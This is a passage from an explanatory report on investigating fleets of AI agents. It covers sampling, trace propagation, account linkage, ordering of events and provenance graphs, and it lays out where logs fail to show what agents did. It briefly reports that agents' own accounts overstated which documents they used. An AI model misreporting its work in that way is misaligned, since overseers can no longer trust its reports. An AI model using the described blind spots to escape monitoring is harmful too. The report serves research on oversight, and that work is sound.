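Keyed sampling makes totals less reliable when a few operators account for most of the activity. Suppose one operator runs 5,000 of 10,000 sessions. A 1% sample of operators will miss that operator 99 times in 100, and the estimated total will be about half the true figure. The other time, the sample will include all 5,000 sessions, and multiplying by 100 will count them as 500,000. Huang and colleagues therefore combine keyed sampling with independent sampling, as in the middle row of the table, and sometimes also guarantee a minimum number of records per group.

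The choice of sampling key matters as much as the sampling rate. The roughly 1,200 agents on the July board all had the same operator, so a 1% sample by operator would have had a 1% chance of including all of them and a 99% chance of including none. When two operators' agents talk to each other, sampling by operator keeps both sides in only 0.01% of cases, which is no better than independent sampling. Sampling by a key that belongs to the exchange, such as the name of a shared channel, would keep both sides or neither.

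Anthropic sampled single tool calls at random, so even if it had been able to link them, it would have had only scattered calls from most sessions. The sample was adequate for Anthropic's purpose of measuring how common certain kinds of action are.

### When complete logs fit more than one history

So far the trouble has come from summaries and samples. Computer scientists have also studied what an analyst can determine from the whole of every log. Tripakis, in the survey *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), defines the problem as follows. L is the set of all runs that a system could produce, where a run is a sequence of events. K is the set of runs that have some property of interest. Observer i sees only certain kinds of event and logs them in the right order, without times. Write Pᵢ(ρ) for the log that observer i gets from run ρ. The property is *jointly observable* if there is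 a function f such that, for every run ρ in L,

ρ is in K exactly when f(P₁(ρ), …, Pₙ(ρ)) = 1.

In other words, no run with the property produces the same set of logs as a run without it.

The simplest failure involves the order of two events. If agent 1 does *a* and agent 2 does *b*, one log contains *a* and the other contains *b* regardless of which came first, so no method of analysis can recover the order from the logs.

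In another of Tripakis's examples, an analyst needs both logs to detect a fault. One log records *a* and the other records *b*, which could be an order and its confirmation. Normal runs alternate between *a* and *b*, and faulty runs have some extra *b*s at the end. Each log looks normal alone, but an analyst with both can compare the number of entries. This works only if the logs have no length limit. If each system keeps only its last 100 lines, both logs will contain 100 entries after any long run, faulty or not.

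No algorithm can determine in advance, for every system, whether a given set of logs will be enough to check a given property, which makes the problem undecidable. Tripakis proved this in 2001, with a journal version in 2004, and showed that it holds even when there are only two observers and finite-state machines can describe both L and K. His first proof used Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings.

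In a small example, agent 1 logs the number of each job it hands out, and agent 2 logs the actions it takes in response. An analyst wants to know which of two software versions agent 2 was running.

| Jobs in agent 1's log | Agent 2's log under version V | Agent 2's log under version W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a b* |
| 2 | *b a* | *a* |
| 1, then 2 | *a b a* | *a b a* |

The version can be identified from the logs after a single job, but after job 1 followed by job 2 the versions' logs are identical. Such a collision is easy to find with two types of job, but with a longer list of job types and action strings, deciding whether any sequence of jobs leads to a collision is exactly the Post correspondence problem.

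The theorem concerns a guarantee for all runs and assumes that they can be arbitrarily long, but real logs are finite. If an analyst can limit the length of a run, a computer can list every possible run, write down the logs each would produce, and look for duplicates. This always finishes, but it may take a long time, because two logs of ten events each fit together in 184,756 orders, and two logs of 20 events each in about 138 billion. The limit makes the question decidable, but the logs can still be ambiguous. The example with *a* and *b* has only two possible runs of two events each, and an analyst still can't tell from the logs which one happened.

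*Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) also identifies a large class of systems for which the question is decidable. In these systems, swapping two neighbouring events in a possible run always gives another possible run, provided no single observer sees both events. The analyst can then recover a property from the logs exactly when it depends only on logged events and such swaps never change it. This class includes the case in which nobody has a model of the system and every sequence of events counts as possible. Fleets of AI agents are probably close to that case, since nobody can list in advance what the agents might do. For example, the logs can show how many e-mails two agents sent, because swaps don't change the number, but they can't show which agent sent the first one unless they contain times or some other evidence of order.

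### When each log shrinks to an alert

Companies may be unwilling to hand over whole logs and may report only whether something looked wrong. Tripakis gives an example of a property that is trivial to check with full logs but can't be checked with such one-bit reports. Agent 1 sends zero, one or two e-mails, and agent 2 sends zero or one. The property holds for three of the six combinations: neither agent sends any, agent 1 sends two and agent 2 sends none, or agent 1 sends none and agent 2 sends one.

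Now suppose each log's owner sends a single bit. When agent 2 has sent no e-mails, agent 1's bit must distinguish one e-mail from zero and from two, so zero and two must get the same value. But when agent 2 has sent one e-mail, agent 1's bit must distinguish zero from two. A single bit can't meet both requirements, whatever rule the recipient uses to combine the bits.

A designer can find out beforehand whether suitable one-bit reports exist if the recipient's rule is to conclude that the property holds when all bits are 1, or if the rule is to conclude this when at least one bit is 1. The question is also decidable under the stricter requirement in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) that, for every run, at least one observer can tell from its own log whether the run is acceptable.

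*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide for every system whether suitable one-bit reports exist if the recipient combines them with the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Tripakis had expected in 2005 that fixing the size of the reports would probably make the general question decidable. Yin calls the new result strictly stronger than Tripakis's theorem, but it seems better to treat it as an answer to a different question, because full logs can settle properties that one-bit reports cannot. In practice, a rule that raises the alarm if any agent does is much easier to analyse than one in which two alerts cancel out.

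### Runs in which every log looks normal

Monitoring software often compares each session with sessions that people have already judged acceptable. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis show in *Inference of Message Sequence Charts* how this can fail even if every comparison is correct. In their example, a fictional nuclear plant stores its amounts of uranium and nitric acid in two separate databases, and the two amounts must stay equal. One client program adds 1 to both amounts, and another doubles both.

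Suppose both amounts start at 1. Both end at 4 if the first client finishes before the second begins, and at 3 if the order is reversed. The designers have approved these two runs. But if the clients overlap, the uranium database can receive the addition first while the nitric acid database receives the doubling first. The uranium amount then ends at 4 and the nitric acid amount at 3.

Each client sent its usual two requests in the usual order, so its log matches an approved run. The uranium database's log matches the first approved run, and the nitric acid database's log matches the second. Each of the four logs looks correct on its own, but the plant has the wrong mixture. Alur and colleagues call such a run an *implied scenario* because any system that can produce the approved runs can also produce this one if its parts act only on what they see locally.

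Here the combined logs do contain the answer, unlike in the case of *a* and *b*. Alur and colleagues prove that complete records of what every participant sent and received determine a single pattern of communication, leaving open only the order of events that no chain of messages connects. An analyst who puts the four logs together will see that the two databases handled the requests in opposite orders, which checking each log by itself would miss.

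The proof needs every message to have one sender and one receiver, and both to log it. It also assumes that identical messages from one participant to another arrive in the order they were sent. Fleets easily violate these conditions, for instance when one agent saves a file that ten others open.

A fleet's designer might want to know beforehand whether the approved runs imply any others. For a finite list of approved runs this is decidable, but in general it is coNP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Alur and colleagues found a fast algorithm for a version in which the system must never get stuck. *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs* (2002), by the same three researchers, allows approved runs to contain loops, so there can be infinitely many of them. The general problem is then undecidable, even if the participants in each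 loop must stay in regular contact. An investigator can more easily test whether one recorded run is approved or implied, meaning that each participant's part of it fits some approved run. The time this takes grows only with the square of the input's size.

Comparing logs in groups catches some implied scenarios, but the designer's problem remains undecidable. Bhateja and Mukund, in *Tagging make local testing of message-passing systems feasible*, cite a proof that this holds even if the analyst can compare all but one of the participants' logs at a time. They propose attaching a tag to every message.

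Suppose agents P, Q, R and S have two approved runs. In run 1, P writes to Q and then to S. In run 2, P and R both write to S. In the actual run, P writes to Q and then to S, and R also writes to S. This matches neither approved run, but the logs of P and Q look like run 1, and those of R and S look like run 2. If every message carries its run number, the mix-up shows immediately, because P marks its message to S with a 1 and S expects a 2.

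Such simple tags miss some implied scenarios when runs contain loops. Bhateja and Mukund therefore use tags that carry a limited amount of information about what the sender had done and received before. Implied scenarios can still occur with these tags, but it becomes decidable whether an approved set has any. A separate layer of software carries the messages and adds the tags without interfering with the participants, so a company could in principle add such a layer beneath agents it did not build. It would have to do so before the agents start, since an investigator can't attach tags to messages that have already arrived.

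## How can separate sessions be tied to one task or operator?

Many companies already tag the requests that their programs send one another. The tag is a random number that identifies the original task, which makes it much simpler than the tags Bhateja and Mukund propose. Every program that works on the task copies the number into its own log, so a search of the logs for that number finds the records of the whole task.

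Without such a number, an analyst has to infer which records belong together. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) compares inference with tagging. Inference works on unmodified programs but needs more data to become accurate enough, while tagging requires changing the programs beforehand. An operator can make that change for its own agents. A company that wants to know whether a thousand customer accounts belong to one person usually has to infer it, since that person is unlikely to supply a common tag.

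### One request, four logs

Suppose the shop's employee asks a coordinating agent to resend last night's failed confirmations. The coordinator has one subagent read the mail log and another send the e-mails through the mail company's tool. The coordinator, the two subagents and the tool are separate programs with separate logs.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a line of text that travels with each request, for example:

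`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters, 00, are the version number. The next 32 identify the trace and stay the same for the whole task. The 16 after those identify the sender's span, which becomes the parent of whatever the receiver does. The final 01 means the sender may have recorded its part.

The employee's request arrives without such a line, so the coordinator's tracing software creates a trace identifier, T, and a span identifier, c0. It sends both whenever the coordinator calls a subagent. The subagent's software opens a new span, records c0 as that span's parent, and puts the new span's identifier into any request it sends.

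| Program | Receives | Records | Sends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | nothing | span c0, no parent | T, c0 |
| Subagent A, reads the mail log | T, c0 | span a1, parent c0 | |
| Subagent B, sends the e-mails | T, c0 | span b1, parent c0 | T, b1 |
| Mail company's tool | T, b1 | span m1, parent b1 | |

Afterwards an analyst collects every record that contains T and places each span under its parent:

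- c0: coordinator, 42 seconds
  - a1: subagent A, 12 seconds
  - b1: subagent B, 20 seconds
    - m1: mail company's tool, 6 seconds

(Tracing software often records making a call and handling it as two spans, so real trees have more levels.) The tree shows that the mail company did its work for subagent B, but not that B's list of addresses came from A, because the list passed through the coordinator's context. If the record of b1 is lost, m1 still contains T, so the analyst can tell which task m1 belonged to but not which subagent asked for it.

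Sampling can also leave holes if each program selects records independently. The programs can avoid this with the keyed sampling that Huang and colleagues describe. If they use the random trace identifier as the key, they keep or drop each tree as a whole.

### From Dapper to agent protocols

Dapper is Google's internal tracing system, and much of today's tracing vocabulary, including spans and trace trees, comes from it. It built on earlier research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace, and by 2010 Google had used it in production for over two years. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries to communicate and schedule work, so engineers could add tracing to those libraries instead of to each program. The core code was under 1,000 lines in C++. Of several thousand applications, only 73 needed manual work to pass the identifiers on correctly.

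Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate that nearly every program supported tracing, because the tracing system cannot detect a program that records nothing. They also found that tracing one request in thousands was enough for many purposes. A sample this small is reasonable for finding out why a service is slow, but it would probably miss rare misuse by a few agents.

Fleets of agents rarely run on such uniform software, so they depend on shared standards. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI describe what each span was for, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project had not officially released these conventions by 21 August 2026. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer versions of the conventions by default, so one fleet can contain several sets of field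 names. Mixed names make it harder to count all tool calls, for instance, but the tree of spans stays intact because the trace and parent identifiers follow W3C's older, stable standard. OpenAI lets customers export the traces of its agent service in OpenTelemetry's format.

Agents often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such calls. MCP now specifies where in a call the trace values go and what they are called. Several libraries were already sending these values, but a library that used different names would have broken the trace. Sending the values does not ensure that anyone records them. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, a guide to the Ruby library, explains that the library passes them through unchanged and that the developer has to connect them to a tracing system.

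The same revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July, removed another join key, the session identifier. Previously a tool's server could issue one, and the agent's software repeated it with every call. Now each call stands alone, so any of the provider's servers can answer it. If information must carry over between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the tool gives the model a basket number to include in later calls. This may even help investigators, because the basket number appears in both the transcript and the tool's records, while the old identifier was hidden from the model. The number would still link the transcripts to the tool's records if one agent passed the basket to another. But telemetry often omits the content of tool calls, including this number, and many tools have no use for one.

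Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks to agents that another team or company may run. A2A's guidance recommends sending W3C trace values with each request. The protocol also has its own task IDs, and context IDs that group the tasks in one conversation. OpenTelemetry is an optional extra in A2A's software kit (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Builders complain that every layer is instrumented separately when a request passes from one agent to another and then through a gateway to several tools.

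### Where the tree breaks

Identifiers can get lost even inside a single program. In *Propagate open telemetry context to agent execution for consolidated tracing*, the developer vietk reports that one part of A2A's Java kit receives the request and another runs the agent, but the trace values don't pass between them, which produces two unconnected traces. Google's libraries avoided this problem by storing the creator's identifiers with any work they deferred. A job that waits in a queue overnight must likewise carry its trace values with it. If one worker handles ten waiting jobs together, its span has ten causes but can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans for such cases.

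When agents have memory, related sessions can be days or weeks apart. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* documents a commercial product in which a caller can resume a conversation by sending its context number again. By default this works for 24 hours, and operators can extend it to 30 days. The agent then begins a new task with the earlier messages in its context, but not the earlier tool calls. For example, an agent might look up a customer's address on 1 March and use it in an e-mail on 20 March. The e-mail's trace won't contain the lookup, although the context number still links the two tasks. If the agent had instead kept the address in an ordinary file, the two tasks might have no number in common.

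In MuleSoft's product, the brokers that pass tasks between agents issue new context and task IDs at every step, and the original client never sees the later ones. To trace a task through the chain by these IDs, an investigator needs each broker's record of which incoming task led to which outgoing one.

Sessions are even harder to link across companies. W3C requires services to pass trace values on, but allows them to start a new trace for privacy reasons, since the values let an outsider connect several requests from one transaction. A company may also distrust outside values because an attacker can send many requests with the same forged identifier, making unrelated tasks look like one. The mail company might therefore record m1 under its own trace identifier. If it also keeps the incoming identifier, the investigator can still link the records. Otherwise, the investigator needs another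 value that appears in both companies' records, such as the number of an accepted message.

Credentials are the usual fallback, because most services record which account made a request. They work badly when many agents share one, as with the stolen credentials of July 2026. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary use at Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant forwards users' questions to specialised agents. A2A has no dedicated field for the user's identity, so every question would have appeared to come from the same service account. Eon therefore put the user and session into the context number. This works because Eon runs both the assistant and the specialised agents, but the current version of A2A discourages clients from creating their own context numbers unless they know how the receiving server will treat them. Only the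 answer's text passed between agents, so Eon also had to add its own record of the query and source tables behind each answer.

Tracing links agents through calls, and posting a message on a shared board does not call the agents that read it. Even perfect tracing would therefore have shown most of the agents in the July incident as separate trees.

### Identifiers for the agents themselves

A trace identifier identifies a task and a credential identifies an account, but neither shows which running copy of an agent did something. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance, such as one chat session, an identifier that others can use to look up information about the system. An investigator could then find out whom to ask about an incident, and anyone affected by a malfunctioning agent could find out who can shut it down. Chan and colleagues think this is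 most warranted for agents that can do a lot, such as make payments or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes binding agents to the legal identity of a person or company, so that somebody is accountable for what the agents do.

By late 2026, parts of this idea exist in several places. OpenTelemetry has a field for an agent's identifier, which developers need to fill in only where it applies. Its example looks like an OpenAI assistant number, which is the same for every session with that assistant, so the shop's 300 instances could all have the same identifier. Kube Agentic Networking is a project for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. It proposes sending a user identifier and an agent identifier along with the trace values, so that each service in a chain could record who it was working for.

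In A2A, an agent publishes its address and skills on an agent card. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but the client must still decide whether to trust that owner. Because the card describes the agent as a service, it doesn't distinguish between individual instances. There is also no standard registry for looking up agents.

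None of this requires an agent to identify itself when it opens an e-mail account or buys something. Such standards help operators who want their agents to be traceable. For other operators' agents, investigators have to rely on inference.

### How much a match is worth

Fellegi and Sunter worked out the classic method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), a statistics paper on deciding whether two records describe the same person. Applied to accounts, it requires two probabilities for each kind of evidence *i*:

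mᵢ = P(the accounts match on *i*, given that they have the same operator)

uᵢ = P(the accounts match on *i*, given that they have different operators).

A match multiplies the odds of a shared operator by mᵢ / uᵢ, and a mismatch multiplies them by (1 − mᵢ) / (1 − uᵢ). The product of these factors over all the evidence is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model provider has a million accounts, and one operator secretly runs 100 of them. An analyst finds two accounts that match on everything in the following table, which uses invented probabilities.

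| Evidence | m | u | m / u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment details | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Same block of network addresses | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Same busiest hour of the day | 60% | 6% | 10 |
| Same unusual opening in the prompts | 80% | 0.4% | 200 |

The likelihood ratio is 2,000 × 500 × 10 × 200, or two billion. The operator's 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, while a million accounts form about 500 billion, so the starting odds that a random pair belongs to the operator are only about 1 to 100 million. Multiplying them by two billion gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Counting pairs gives the same odds, because about 238 of the operator's pairs should match on all four kinds of evidence, and about 12 unrelated pairs should match by chance.

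If the payment details differ, the first factor is 0.8 instead of 2,000, and the probability falls below 1%. The probability also depends heavily on how many accounts the operator has. With 20,000 accounts instead of 100, the starting odds are about 1 to 2,500, and the probability that two accounts share an operator is 99.7% even if their payment details differ, as long as everything else matches. The analyst will rarely know the operator's number of accounts in advance and has to estimate it, along with m and u, for example from accounts whose operators are already known.

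Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. The analyst links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and has people examine the rest. For given error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the operator is the same, which is often false. Two students at one university may share a block of network addresses and use the same popular coding tool, which begins every prompt the same way. Suppose that 40% of unrelated pairs that share an address block also share a prompt opening. The factor for wording is then 2 instead of 200, and the probability for the pair in the table falls from 95% to about 17%.

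Errors grow when analysts combine matched pairs into groups. If account A matches B and B matches C, analysts tend to assign all three to one operator, although A and C may have nothing in common. A single false match between two large groups then merges them.

### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

Anthropic faced this problem in a case it disclosed in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which it doesn't offer commercially in China. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which many legitimate customers probably exceed.

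Anthropic cites shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing as evidence linking DeepSeek's accounts, similar to the evidence in the table above. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached the models by several routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

Matches between accounts cannot show who operates them. To identify operators, Anthropic relied largely on request metadata, the data sent with a request besides its text. Anthropic says this metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Some other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

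Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind a session. Anthropic describes one proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Payment details and network addresses would link these accounts to the reseller, but they would not show which requests came from a particular AI company. An analyst would have to use each request's metadata, wording and timing to identify that company's traffic.

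Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but published neither the underlying records nor an error rate, so outsiders can't calculate a likelihood ratio for them. Metadata that points to a named employee would be much stronger evidence than similar timing, but its strength depends on what the metadata was and how easily somebody could have faked it.

### Requests that the provider cannot group

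A provider may know which account sent a request but not which session it came from. This problem limited Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. For Claude Code, Anthropic could measure how long the agent worked without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic had no such measure for customers who build their own agents on its models, so it had a model rate individual tool calls for risk and autonomy instead. Those ratings can't be used to distinguish one agent that makes 1,000 calls overnight from 1,000 agents that make one call each, so they are of little help in estimating how many agents a customer runs.

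The customer's harness normally tracks which session each request belongs to and could send an identifier with it with almost no overhead. OpenTelemetry has a conversation identifier for this purpose, but it goes into the customer's telemetry, which the provider doesn't necessarily receive.

Without it, the provider can weigh the text of requests the same way as evidence about accounts. If a request repeats 40 earlier messages word for word, it almost certainly continues the same session or a copy of it, because unrelated sessions hardly ever share that much history. Identical opening instructions don't change the odds, because m and u are both close to 100%, meaning that related and unrelated sessions nearly always share them.

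## Can logs show what happened first and what influenced what?

After finding the records that belong together, an analyst usually has to put them in order. Most records have timestamps, but they come from different machines, whose clocks disagree slightly. Suppose every clock is within 50 milliseconds of the true time. One log has an agent deleting a file at 12:00:00.000, and another has a second agent opening it at 12:00:00.080. If the first clock was slow and the second fast, the second agent may have opened the file before it was deleted. The timestamps establish the order only if they differ by more than 100 milliseconds, twice the possible error. The computer scientist Stoller therefore defines two relations between events, "definitely occurred before" and "possibly occurred before". METR's interpolated times, most of which were right to within a minute, are usually accurate enough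 to order two posts five minutes apart, but not two posts ten seconds apart.

### Order without clocks

Messages can settle the order of events even if every clock is wrong, because nobody can receive a message before somebody has sent it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, built a definition on this. Event *a* *happened before* event *b* if one of three things is true:

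1. The same agent did both, and did *a* first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them *concurrent*, even if they were hours apart.

Suppose three of the shop's agents, A, B and C, work on the failed confirmations. A and C use the same password for the customer database. A sends B a list of addresses, and B sends C the finished drafts.

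| Event | What the agent does | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | A logs in to the database | (1, 0, 0) |
| a2 | A sends the addresses to B | (2, 0, 0) |
| a3 | A logs out | (3, 0, 0) |
| b1 | B opens the e-mail template | (0, 1, 0) |
| b2 | B receives the addresses | (2, 2, 0) |
| b3 | B sends the drafts to C | (2, 3, 0) |
| c1 | C logs in to the database | (0, 0, 1) |
| c2 | C receives the drafts | (2, 3, 2) |
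| c3 | C logs out | (2, 3, 3) |

A *vector clock* is a list with one counter for each agent. An agent adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. The recipient keeps the larger value of each counter. At b2, for example, B has (0, 1, 0) and receives (2, 0, 0). B keeps the larger values, (2, 1, 0), and adds 1 to its own counter for the event, which gives (2, 2, 0).

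One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other event's matching counter and at least one is smaller. So a1 happened before c3, although A never wrote to C. A's logout at a3 is concurrent with everything C did. Of the 36 pairs of events, 13 have no order.

Lamport's own scheme uses a single counter instead of a list. It never gives an earlier event a higher number than a later one, but it also ranks events that have no order. Here a3 would get the number 3 and c3 the number 6, so a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first.

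An analyst can compute vector clocks afterwards, even if the agents didn't keep them, provided the logs identify each message as recorded by both the sender and the receiver. The parent links in a trace tree supply some of the same information.

Sorting events by time can mislead an investigator even if all the clocks are perfect. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which one agent tests a piece of code and another decides whether to merge it into a project. The tests pass, and the second agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the second agent merges the code before the message about the failure arrives. The failure and the merge are concurrent, so the failure cannot have affected the decision. But a log sorted by time lists the failure first, which makes it look as if the agent ignored it. Bollig's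 software uses vector clocks to base each decision only on events that the deciding agent could have learned about.

Logs can clear an agent in this way only if they cover every route between the agents. If the tester had also saved the failure in a shared file, the second agent could have read it there without receiving a message.

### Moments that may never have happened

Some questions concern several agents at the same moment. Were A and C ever logged in at once? Did the fleet's open orders ever exceed its budget? To answer these, an analyst has to consider *global states*, each of which specifies how far every agent had got. An agent with m events has m + 1 possible positions, from having done nothing to having done everything, so n agents have up to

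(m + 1)ⁿ

global states. That is 4³ = 64 for the three agents in the table, and 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, for ten agents with 100 events each. Messages rule out some of these. A global state is *consistent* if it contains no message that somebody has received but nobody has sent, which leaves 28 of the 64.

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) distinguishes between conditions that *possibly* held and those that *definitely* held. A condition possibly held if it is true at some point in at least one order of events that fits the logs, and definitely held if it is true at some point in every such order.

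A and C were possibly logged in at the same time, but not definitely, because A may have logged out before C logged in. If A had never logged out, they would definitely have overlapped, because A logged in before sending the addresses, the drafts depended on those addresses, and C stayed logged in until after the drafts arrived.

Cooper and Marzullo were writing about debugging, where a possible error is nearly as useful as an actual one because it almost certainly points to a bug. Somebody who wants to hold an operator responsible for an overlap needs the answer "definitely". If the agents exchanged no messages and the timestamps are useless, the logs can rarely support that answer for a temporary overlap.

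The two researchers' algorithms go through the global states one by one, so they become impractical for a large fleet. *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) proved that checking whether a condition possibly held is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every kind of condition. For example, if 50 agents exchange no messages and each switches one setting from off to on, every combination of settings is a consistent global state, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, states. Checking whether some complicated rule about the settings possibly held means checking whether any combination satisfies it. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

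Many practical questions are easier. Chase and Garg identify a class of conditions, which they call linear, that a computer can check efficiently. The class includes "all of these agents were logged in at once", because each part of that condition concerns only one agent. Timestamps also help because they can order events that no message connects. According to *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, checking conditions with roughly synchronised clocks is more efficient than relying on happened-before alone, under reasonable assumptions. AI agents typically take seconds over each step, so timestamps from ordinary clocks, if recorded, will probably answer most questions about the order of events in a fleet.

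### Who wrote the file and who read it

An earlier event could have affected a later one, but so could thousands of other earlier events. A provenance record narrows these down by listing which data each step used and produced. The usual vocabulary for these records comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard with three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, in this standard, is whatever person, company or program is responsible for an activity.

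Suppose an instance in session s-60 reads the shop's mail log and saves a list of failures as failures.csv. Another instance, in session s-61, opens the file and e-mails the customers on the list. The provenance graph has four main links.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails | was generated by | Sending step in s-61 |
| Sending step in s-61 | used | failures.csv |
| failures.csv | was generated by | Reading step in s-60 |
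| Reading step in s-60 | used | Mail log |

Further links can record which instance carried out each step and that the instance acted on behalf of the shop. An analyst can follow the links back from a wrong e-mail to the mail log, or forward from an error in the mail log to everything it may have affected. The two sessions don't need a common trace identifier, because the file connects them.

The second link can be traced only if s-61's read of the file was logged. If the log recorded only writes, the e-mails would have no recorded source, and the analyst would have to guess one from the timing.

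Such guesses can be wrong. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives an example in which several agents are fixing a bug and share a description of the database. Two of them read version 3. Another agent then saves version 4, which describes a different type of database, and the first two finish their work without looking at it. No error message appears. In a log of writes, their work comes after version 4 and would appear to be based on it. A useful read log must therefore include the file's version as well as its name.

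S-Bus, Khan's software, records reads on the server that holds the shared documents, so it doesn't depend on the agents to report them. But an agent can keep using a document that is already in its context without fetching it again. In Khan's main test, the server had logged a read in the same step for only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared documents. Counting all earlier reads in the session raised this to 99.8% of the references that agents reported, so a read log has to cover the whole session. The agents' own statements are evidently poor evidence of use, because they overstated what the agents had used by 32% according to a language model that checked them and by 49% according to a human checker.

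*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's provenance standard to prompts, model calls and responses, and is meant for any workflow that includes AI agents. Its test case is a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model decides how a metal 3D printer should print each layer, based partly on its earlier decisions. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision can affect many later ones. An engineer can start from a faulty layer and use the provenance graph to find the prompts, sensor data and decisions behind it.

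Developers have to add PROV-AGENT's recording code to their tools beforehand. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs provenance from existing logs and joins several runs in one graph. This is closer to what someone investigating a fleet needs, although a link inferred from a log is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time.

### Everything in the context

An analyst can often read an ordinary program's code to find out which input affected which output. This doesn't work for a language model, because it draws on its whole context for each word it produces. Any document in the context may have shaped any later output, so a cautious analyst has to link each output to everything the instance had read by then. Computer forensics specialists call the resulting growth in links *dependency explosion*.

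If each session reads files from five earlier sessions and no paths overlap, a session has 5 sessions one step back, 25 two steps back and 625 four steps back. The shop has only 300 sessions, so the paths would overlap, and most sessions would soon be linked to most earlier ones. A shared message board can create even more links. If each of the 1,200 agents in the July incident had listed all 63,000 messages once, the graph would have about 76 million links from messages to agents, and probably few of them would matter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such graphs are slow to query and suggests capturing full provenance only for high-risk actions.

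*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between using a document and depending on it. Software can log that a step used a document. The step depends on the document only if it would have gone differently without the document, and an analyst always has to infer that. An agent's written reasoning is not enough to show dependence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

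A provenance graph is therefore better at ruling out influence than at proving it. If the log records every read and the graph has no path from a file to an e-mail, the file did not influence the e-mail. If there is a path, the file could have influenced the e-mail but did not necessarily do so.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that tries to identify real influences after a run. It looks for outputs that carry over earlier content and for decisions that the content affected less directly. In the paper's own 400 test scenarios, about 92% of the influences it reported were real, and it found about 93% of the real ones. The 92% figure depends on how common real influences are, so among 76 million mostly meaningless links, a much larger share of its reports would probably be false.

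### Which step caused the failure?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can infer causes from a transcript. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and models have to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

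Part of the difficulty was that the logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records and tested how much the additional information helps. The following scores are for a model that could search the record and knew the correct answer to the original task.

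| Available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with the option of rerunning the system | 67% | 33% |

Having the inputs and system details nearly doubled the share of steps that the model identified. That is a good reason to keep the content that telemetry omits by default.

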